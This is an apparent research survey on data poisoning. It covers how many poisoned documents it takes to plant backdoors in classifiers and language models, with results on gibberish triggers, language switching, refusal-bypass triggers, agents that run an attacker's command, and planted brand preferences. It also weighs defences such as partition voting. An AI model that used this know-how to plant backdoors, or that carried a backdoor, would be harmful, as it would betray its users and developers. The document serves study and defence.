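Experiments on a language model also suggest that clean data give little protection. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B by fine-tuning it on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It usually reached that rate with about 1,000 or more. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the percentage of data that was poisoned.

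The amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, so they don't show what a thousandfold increase would do. They do show that the dose can be independent of the amount of clean data without being small. One reason the dose isn't small may be that an attacker can't increase the strength of a sentence the way they can increase the intensity of a pixel.

### One poisoned sample

In most datasets the attacker won't know of a feature that is always zero. Peinemann and colleagues therefore let the attacker pick a random direction, meaning a random combination of all the features. If there are many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given clean sample, so each clean sample provides only a little evidence against the poison. But those small amounts can add up. Let R be the length of the longest clean sample, treated as a vector, and let q be the largest cosine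 between the poison's direction and any clean sample (0 means a right angle). The proof then requires a poisoned sample of length

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(NqR + \sqrt{N^2q^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

When q = 0, this reduces to the earlier 1/√C. Otherwise r has to grow roughly in proportion to N, so clean data do dilute the poison in this version, and the attacker compensates with a more extreme sample.

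The proof can require a poisoned sample far longer than an attack needs in practice. One of the test datasets, Spambase, has about 2,000 training emails with 57 features each. A random direction there has a q of about 0.5, so the formula gives a poisoned email about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. In the experiment, a poisoned email no longer than the longest clean one was enough. The formula overestimates the length because it assumes that every clean sample counteracts the poison as strongly as possible.

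Earlier proofs that one poisoned sample can be enough assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs only general facts, such as the training method, the size of the training set, and bounds on the inputs and outputs.

The theorem for neural networks has more conditions. The network must consist of ReLUs, units that turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. It can't have bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. The layers must be very wide, and training must move the weights only slightly from their random starting values. The attacker also has to know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned sample.

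The ban on bias terms matters because without them, doubling an input doubles the output. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned sample to a photograph, the photograph hardly affects the output, and the network gives the answer it learned for the poison. Most image classifiers in use don't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that one sample is enough for them.

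Peinemann and colleagues also tested linear models and small ReLU networks on seven datasets, including spam, phishing sites and CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into vehicles and animals. In every classification task, one poisoned sample made the model give the attacker's label to all triggered test inputs, with at most a modest loss of accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which is probably too large for an ordinary picture file. They didn't study whether a defender could detect the poison, and a filter that removes outliers might well catch it.

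### The price of using less poison

An attacker can thus make up for a small number of poisoned samples with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated the exchange rate. In their model, two classes form Gaussian clouds. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those samples by a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. (Here π is just a symbol for a fraction, not 3.14.)

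They compared two learners. The first has fixed features and can only adjust the weight it puts on each one, like a linear classifier. The poison tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input is shifted by α as well, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα². To keep this push constant while using less poison, the attacker needs

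$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

The second learner can also develop a feature of its own, as neural networks do. It has a unit that measures the input along one direction and squares the result. On clean data this unit gets no weight. The poison gives it a weight proportional to πα², and for a triggered input the squared measurement is about α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴ and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

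An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times stronger against the first learner (the square root of 100) but only about 3.2 times stronger against the second (the fourth root). The table applies the formulas to a case where clean accuracy is 93% and the attacker wants 90% of triggered inputs misclassified. It gives trigger strength in standard deviations of the clean data.

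| Poisoned share of the class | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 250 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,500 | 60 |

Both learners lose clean accuracy in proportion to π², so the loss is negligible when π is small. A security auditor who assumed fixed features would overestimate how conspicuous a trigger has to be, by a factor of 13 at a poisoned share of 0.01%.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can be enough for language models of very different sizes. Their law only partly explains that finding, because clean data still dilute the backdoor, though slowly. With a fixed number of poisoned samples, π is proportional to 1/N, so the trigger strength must grow as the fourth root of N. If the training set grows ten thousandfold, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong.

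The model is also very simple. It has a single unit, and the main formulas assume that the unit's direction is already the best one for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction too, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

They confirmed the two exponents for poisoned shares between 1% and 36%, far above the shares in most attacks on language models. For the tests based on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they drew artificial samples from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and spread as the images. In a separate experiment, at every poisoned share they tried, a neural network that could learn features needed a weaker trigger than the same network with frozen features. This result supports the direction of the effect but not the exact exponent.

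### When a stronger trigger backfires

The calculation above assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. The trigger's strength at test time is often limited. For example, a sticker on a stop sign has to be small enough not to attract attention. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the trigger at test time and varied only its strength in the training data. As that strength increased, attack success rose and then fell.

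The corner pixel shows why. Its weight v rises with the strength r of the poisoned sample until r reaches 1/√C, and then falls as 1/r. If the pixel is very bright in the poisoned image, a tiny weight is enough to classify that image as a vehicle, but that weight gives a moderately bright pixel in a test photograph little effect. Peinemann and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker can make the test-time trigger as strong as necessary.

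Flynn and colleagues proved that such a peak exists for a family of linear-type classifiers on Gaussian data, including cases with more features than training samples. They saw the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison: making the training trigger too strong weakened the backdoor. Clean accuracy rose as the trigger got stronger, because poisoned samples that are easy to classify interfere less with learning the rest.

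They also found that the most damaging trigger points in the direction in which clean data vary least. The extreme case is an unused pixel, which doesn't vary at all. For one common type of loss, their formula implies that even with the best training strength, the weight on the trigger shrinks in proportion to the square root of the poison rate when that rate is small. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore makes the attack ten times weaker, as Seddik and Seddik also found for fixed features.

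### Why general damage takes more poison

An attacker who wants to spoil predictions on ordinary inputs has to overcome the clean data, because the clean data consist of such inputs. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that these attacks had worked poorly. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, a leading attack had reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for a small image network on MNIST and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

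The attack changed the MNIST network's weights by 74% in relative terms and left accuracy at 98%. When Lu and colleagues overwrote the weights directly, a relative change of only 50% reduced accuracy to 73%. Harmful versions of the network therefore existed closer to the original than the poisoned one, so the researchers asked which models an attacker can produce by poisoning at all.

Suppose the attacker has a particular bad classifier in mind. Training can stop there only if the samples, taken together, no longer push the weights in any direction. The clean samples that the bad classifier gets wrong push the weights away from it, so the poison has to push back equally hard. In logistic regression, a standard linear method, there is a limit to how hard a single poisoned sample can push in support of the bad classifier. If a sample fits that classifier well, its loss is already low and training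 mostly ignores it. The maximum is about 0.28 on a scale where s is the average push of the clean samples away from the bad classifier. The ratio of poisoned to clean samples must therefore be at least

$$\frac{s}{0.28}$$

Below this threshold, no poison can produce that classifier. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because the influence of one sample grows without limit as the sample gets more extreme.

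The threshold depends strongly on the classifier the attacker chooses. Suppose the classifier mislabels 20% of the clean samples and gives every sample a score of +3 or −3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Then s is 0.46, and the attacker needs about 1.6 poisoned samples for every clean one. If every score is +1 or −1 instead, the same error rate makes s negative and the threshold zero. The formula also gives zero for the backdoor in the corner pixel, because nothing in the clean data counts against it.

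These thresholds don't set a minimum dose for a given loss of accuracy, because an attacker can aim for a less confident classifier that makes the same mistakes. But reaching that classifier with very little poison may require extremely large samples, which the theorem allows but the limits of real data often rule out.

### Which datasets resist

Suya and colleagues tested the best known indiscriminate attacks on undefended linear classifiers. They kept the poisoned samples within a realistic range and added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The table shows some of the results for support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier.

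| Task | Error before the attack | Increase in error (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Income from census data (Adult) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam in the Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

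The last two columns describe the clean data as the classifier represents it. The first divides the distance between the two classes by the spread within each class, and the second divides it by the range in which the attacker can place samples. Suya and colleagues found that tasks with high values on both measures mostly resisted the attacks. The error before the attack was a poor predictor of resistance. When they removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the initial error dropped to 0.2%, but the attack still added 33 percentage points.

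The range matters because it limits how far poisoning can raise the error. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the poisoned classifier's total can't be higher than the clean classifier's on the same data. If the clean classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 5 on any permitted poisoned sample, 3% poison brings its total to at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17. For the usual losses, the error rate is never higher than the loss, so the attack can't push the error above 17%. If a permitted sample could have a loss of 50, the bound would be 1.52, which is too high to limit the error rate.

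The proofs cover linear classifiers, and they describe the best possible attack exactly only for one-dimensional Gaussian data. On real datasets the two measures correlate with the damage, which doesn't prove that they cause it, but changing them does seem to help. When Suya and colleagues filtered out extreme emails from Enron, the attack raised the error by about 26 points instead of 32. In another experiment they trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network, and the poison did less damage the longer the network had trained.

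Much of the damage on Enron came from the learner. At this dose, Kearns and Li's bound on malicious noise makes an error of about 3% unavoidable in the worst case, but the undefended classifier's error was roughly ten times that.

Separation and spread may help to determine the conjecture's n, but the room for poison can grow while n stays the same. Suya and colleagues also found the same kind of gap between certificates and indiscriminate attacks on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. A version of partition voting can't guarantee its prediction for any test digit once an attacker poisons 600 of the 60,000 training images, or 1%. The best indiscriminate attack they knew of used 3% poison and only reduced an undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to around 90%. The gap exists partly because the certificate has to assume that a single poisoned sample takes over a whole voter, which often wouldn't happen.

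### General damage to language models

For language models, a common measure of general quality is *perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with different amounts of poison. The poisoned documents were short chats in which a fixed trigger led to gibberish or a passage in French. Halder and colleagues then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison. The relative increase approximately followed a power law,

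$$\Delta \approx K\varepsilon^a$$

where ε is the poison rate and K is a constant. The damage depends on the rate, so someone who adds a fixed number of poisoned documents does less and less general harm as the clean data grow.

The exponent a wasn't a whole number, which is surprising. A small share ε of poison should move the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum, where the loss is nearly flat, so this move should raise the loss only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that a = 2 is the general rule when the loss is smooth and training has reached such a minimum. Their explanation for the fractional exponent is that language models learn a lot from rare examples.

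They illustrate this with a solvable model in which each sample provides evidence about one of many separate quantities. If every quantity has thousands of clean samples, the poison shifts each estimate by an amount proportional to ε, and the squared error falls as ε². If each has only a few clean samples, a single poisoned one can ruin the estimate. Less poison then means fewer ruined estimates, but each of them is as bad as before, so the total error falls only in proportion to ε. A hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage ten thousandfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. (This assumes a fixed cap on the influence of extreme samples. If the learner adjusts the cap to suit the poison rate, both exponents change.)

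The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis. The measured exponent drifts during training and differs between model sizes, so no single value of a describes language models in general. The experiments also used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so the power law may not hold at the tiny rates that matter for web-scale data.

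## Language models pretrained with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Planting a backdoor in a language model seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, while general damage depends on their share of the training data. The main evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who pretrained 72 language models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

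Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. The attack that Souly and colleagues copied originally poisoned 0.1% of the data. For their largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute's short announcement of the results, concludes that poisoning may be more feasible than people had believed.

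### The models and the poison

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. It comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set and trained every combination with three random seeds.

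The backdoor was a *denial-of-service* attack, which makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. An attacker could put it on a website to make models useless when they read the page. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this attack mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, often shows up reliably only after someone has fine-tuned the model to write code.

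To measure success, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the model gives the T tokens of a continuation the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model that picks every token from 50 equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 50. Without the trigger, the continuations mostly had a perplexity between 10 and 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level of increase.

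### Results by model size

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded by a wide margin at every size with 250. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts for the models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
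| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

If the attack had depended on the proportion of poisoned documents in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest, or roughly 5,400. Doubling the number of poisoned documents to 500 didn't make the larger models' gibberish much worse, so adding more seems to have little effect once the backdoor is in place.

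The timing of the backdoor's appearance supports the same conclusion. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor began to appear after the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the training set contained 250 or 500 of them. This also explains why 100 documents were not enough. The 600-million-parameter models needed somewhat more, about 150 to 250.

In the table, the larger models also train on more clean data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The extra clean data might dilute the poison while the larger model compensates, since larger models generally learn from fewer examples. The extra runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents as its training set varied from 6 to 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model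 gave a similar result.

These runs are also evidence against the theory of Seddik and Seddik, which implies that four times as much clean data requires four times as much poison if the trigger stays the same. The runs showed nothing close to that increase. But a fourfold range is narrow, and variation between runs could easily hide a weak effect of clean data.

### Switching from English to German

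Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its developers had released saved copies from many points in pretraining, so the researchers could resume training halfway through instead of starting from scratch. For each poisoned sample, they inserted the trigger at a random point in a text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

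The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had been trained on far more clean text.

When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Training processes samples in batches, which contain 1,024 samples each for Pythia, and adjusts the model once per batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Packing a hundred poisoned samples into two batches instead of ten would reduce the number of those adjustments from ten to two.

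An extreme version of this test used batches made up entirely of poison. The attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 samples. This dose was again independent of the amount of earlier clean data, whether 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches, but it was much larger than 250. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered thinly through the training data, where this effect is small.

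Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues waited until the attack worked almost every time, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

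Another run included five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

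### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues tested the widest range of clean data at a fixed model size by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. As they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples still largely determined whether the attack worked. The models kept refusing harmful requests without the trigger.

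The researchers repeated the Llama experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama, and they couldn't determine why because OpenAI hasn't published how the service trains models. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

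A program that searches for simple equations fitted these German results with

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where N is the total number of samples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Under this formula, the β needed for a given success rate grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the dose for 80% success by about a sixth. Going from 100,000 to 10 billion would raise it by about another fifth. This is why the title of the paper calls the number "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas fit the data about as well, so the second figure is only an illustration. Their formula for the Pythia runs doesn't contain N at all.

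The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the model, affected the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the German experiment with 1,000 samples, the attack needed 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, though the attacker usually can't choose the rate.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean samples afterwards almost completely removed the backdoor from Llama. When all the poison came at the end, the attack needed more poisoned samples after 10,000 clean samples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but here more clean data did raise the dose.

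For Llama, the researchers increased only the number of harmless requests in the clean data, up to 100,000. The clean data also included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, but the researchers always used as many of these as there were poisoned samples. The experiment shows that a large amount of loosely related data gives little protection. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer added a hundred times more refusals.

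### When clean data helps the attacker

Closely related clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

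Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training links German to the task, which makes up most of each sample, and the effect vanishes in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the tendency towards German, so only the name is left to explain the difference. In their simple statistical model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to prompts with the trigger is

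$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 3% with the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with the 100,000 clean ones added. As the amount of clean data grows without limit, L approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share.

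This account of how a fixed count could matter explains only part of the results. When batches contained less than one poisoned sample on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues almost certainly averaged far less than one per batch. If its batches were as large as Pythia's, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 124,000 of them, of which at most 250 contained any poison. The models still learned the backdoor, perhaps because the gibberish documents showed the unwanted behaviour directly and reinforced it over hundreds of tokens, whereas the number lists pointed to German only indirectly.

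The number of poisoned examples required also differs between behaviours and models. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned number lists, and in *SilentCall* no backdoor was reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 is specific to one attack, but the required number may change little as clean data grow in other attacks too.

### What the experiments leave open

Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors and didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive full post-training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

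The largest training set, at 260 billion tokens, was also small by current standards. K2-Horizon's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, 58 times as many. 250 of these documents would make up 0.000003% of the tokens in a training set that size. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern stops holding before that point, but the study included no training set that large.

The experiments also start with the poison already in the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to post on 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

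### Comparison with N/n

The result neither proves nor refutes the lethal dose conjecture, because Souly and colleagues tested undefended training and the conjecture concerns the best possible defence. But the dose they observed and the conjectured ceiling behave very differently as the training set grows. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, then 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. Suppose that a model needs 10,000 clean documents to learn the behaviour under attack, which here means continuing a certain kind of passage sensibly. This value of n is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The conjectured ceiling is then

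$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{155{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 15{,}500$$

which is about 60 times the 250 documents that were enough in practice. With the same n, the ceiling for the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion tokens is only about 700, or three times the dose that worked. The gap widens because the ceiling grows in proportion to N and the observed dose hardly moves. For 15.1 trillion tokens the ceiling would be around 900,000 documents. If 250 were still enough, undefended training would be failing at less than a three-thousandth of what the conjecture allows.

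The figure of 60 depends heavily on n. If the behaviour took a million documents to learn, the ceiling for the largest model would be about 155, below the dose that worked. The conjecture also leaves out a constant factor, and in one of its simplest test cases, the noisy coin, a learner can tolerate far more than N/n poisoned samples. So the figure only illustrates how large the gap might be and doesn't measure how much better a defence could do.

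The meaning of n is unclear for an input with a trigger, because the conjecture defines the correct answer as the most likely one in clean data, and the trigger never appears there. A developer would presumably want the model to ignore the trigger and continue the passage as usual. In that case n is the same as for the passage without the trigger, and the ceiling grows with the training set as calculated above.

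For other attacks, the text after the trigger has to be memorized, like an entry in a telephone book. Suppose the trigger is the name of a tiny company that appears in no clean document, and the attacker wants the model to give a false name for its founder. No amount of other text helps the model learn the right name, so n is effectively infinite and N/n is zero. A single poisoned document could then be the only evidence, and a larger training set would offer no protection unless it included information about the company. The conjecture would therefore predict a fixed dose for such an attack.

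The gibberish attack looks much easier to defend against. Most of each poisoned document consists of random tokens, so a filter that removes highly improbable text would probably catch it, though Souly and colleagues didn't test this. If the filter worked, the dose needed for this attack would rise well above 250 documents. But an attacker could switch to fluent text, such as the German translations, so a claim about every attack needs a certificate.

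### The cost of outvoting 250 documents

Partition voting can in principle provide that certificate. Under the rule that Ghitu and Wicker use, the winning token has to lead by 501 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree on every token. If 90% of the models typically chose the winning token and 5% chose the runner-up, the developer would need about 590 models. If those shares were 60% and 20%, the developer would need more than 1,250.

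With 501 models voting, each would get about 309,000 of the 155 million documents, or 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. The developer could instead give every voter 13 billion parameters. Training them all would take about as much computing as training the single model, because each voter reads only 1/501 of the data. But every voter would have far too little text for its size, and running the system would take 501 times as much computing per token. Giving each voter 260 billion tokens of its own would require 130 trillion tokens.

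The assumed n of 10,000 shows why the conjecture's ceiling is far above what any defence a developer would want to use could reach. By the earlier estimate, partition voting guarantees protection against about 0.4 N/n poisoned documents, so 15,500 voters could withstand roughly 6,200. Each voter would be trained on 10,000 documents, or 17 million tokens. That might be enough to learn the one behaviour under attack, but a language model has to do thousands of other things, many of which take much more data to learn, so the defence would sacrifice most of the model's usefulness to protect one easy behaviour.

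More data makes voting less wasteful if the dose stays fixed. Splitting 15.1 trillion tokens among 501 voters gives each one about 30 billion, enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The number of voters depends only on how many poisoned documents the developer wants to withstand, so any additional text can be used to improve the voters. Each would still be much weaker than a single model trained on all the data.

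A developer who doesn't need a proof might need far fewer models. If 250 poisoned documents are divided at random among five models that vote, each model receives about 50, and even 100 weren't enough to backdoor a model of any size in the experiments. Wang and Feizi's vote of 16 image models weakened a small backdoor attack in the same way. The attacker could respond by planting around a thousand documents, or fewer if they could predict which model would receive each document and target three of the five. Souly and colleagues didn't test this defence, which would also leave each model with only a fifth of the training data.

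## Harder behaviours and later training stages

Souly and colleagues found the figure of 250 documents in an easy case, a backdoor that produces gibberish, tested before any post-training. Many attackers will want more complicated behaviour, and a finished assistant or agent has also been through post-training on clean data, which might remove a backdoor. Either difference could raise the number of poisoned documents needed.

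### What survives post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poison in pretraining data still affects a finished chatbot. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included examples of safe behaviour.

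Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over a rival, or accept a false fact, whoever was asking.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost intact. It worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The backdoor for confidential text also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models. The models with planted beliefs kept a consistent bias in the attacker's favour. (An attack counted as persistent if it had any measurable effect, which is a low bar.)

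The backdoor for harmful requests didn't survive safety training. The trigger often made the models' text incoherent, but it didn't consistently increase unsafe answers, as measured by a safety classifier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models weren't capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour, because they had seen only 5% of the data in a full training run. If so, a more capable model might have kept the backdoor, and the failure is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

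When they repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, it clearly survived post-training at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts, so post-training doesn't seem to raise the dose needed for gibberish by much. The experiment can't show whether the count or the rate matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

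### Agents poisoned during pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each. Poison again made up 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that carry out a user's request by running commands on a computer.

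One of the two triggers they tested was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary-looking text that would appear in a particular victim's requests without the attacker's help. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, because a real agent would encounter the trigger repeatedly.

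With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. These are averages over three training runs that differed a lot. For example, the middle model's success rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

Counting any success in 32 makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command in 50.9% of single tries with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every request had the same 1.8% chance, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would be

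$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The observed share was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests, and most were nearly immune.

Clean post-training made this backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked 30% of the time on average straight after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say the rate was low at first because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks then changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

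The wording of the poison mattered as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Switching from the stronger style to the weaker one cut the largest model's success rate from 92.7% to 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and from 10.5% to zero with the rare one. A dose is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the documents contain.

To find out how little poison was enough, Hu and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, once at each dose. The success rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents (0.01% of the tokens) and 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005%). They attributed the slightly higher rate at the lowest dose to chance. The model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect at 2,500 documents is probably real, but it is small. Those 2,500 documents contain around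 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

### Beliefs without a trigger

Unlike an attacker who plants a backdoor, one who wants to change how a model portrays a well-known company has to compete with all the other training data about it.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival brands in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest saw 2.6 billion tokens and the largest 52 billion. The poison for each pair of brands was 40 short passages, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the text. The researchers then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean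 models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

Poisoning at the 0.1% rate raised this figure by about 19 to 21 points at every model size. After supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples, 7.4 points of the smallest model's 18.6-point increase remained, or 40%. The 709-million-parameter model kept 4% of its increase and the largest model kept 14%.

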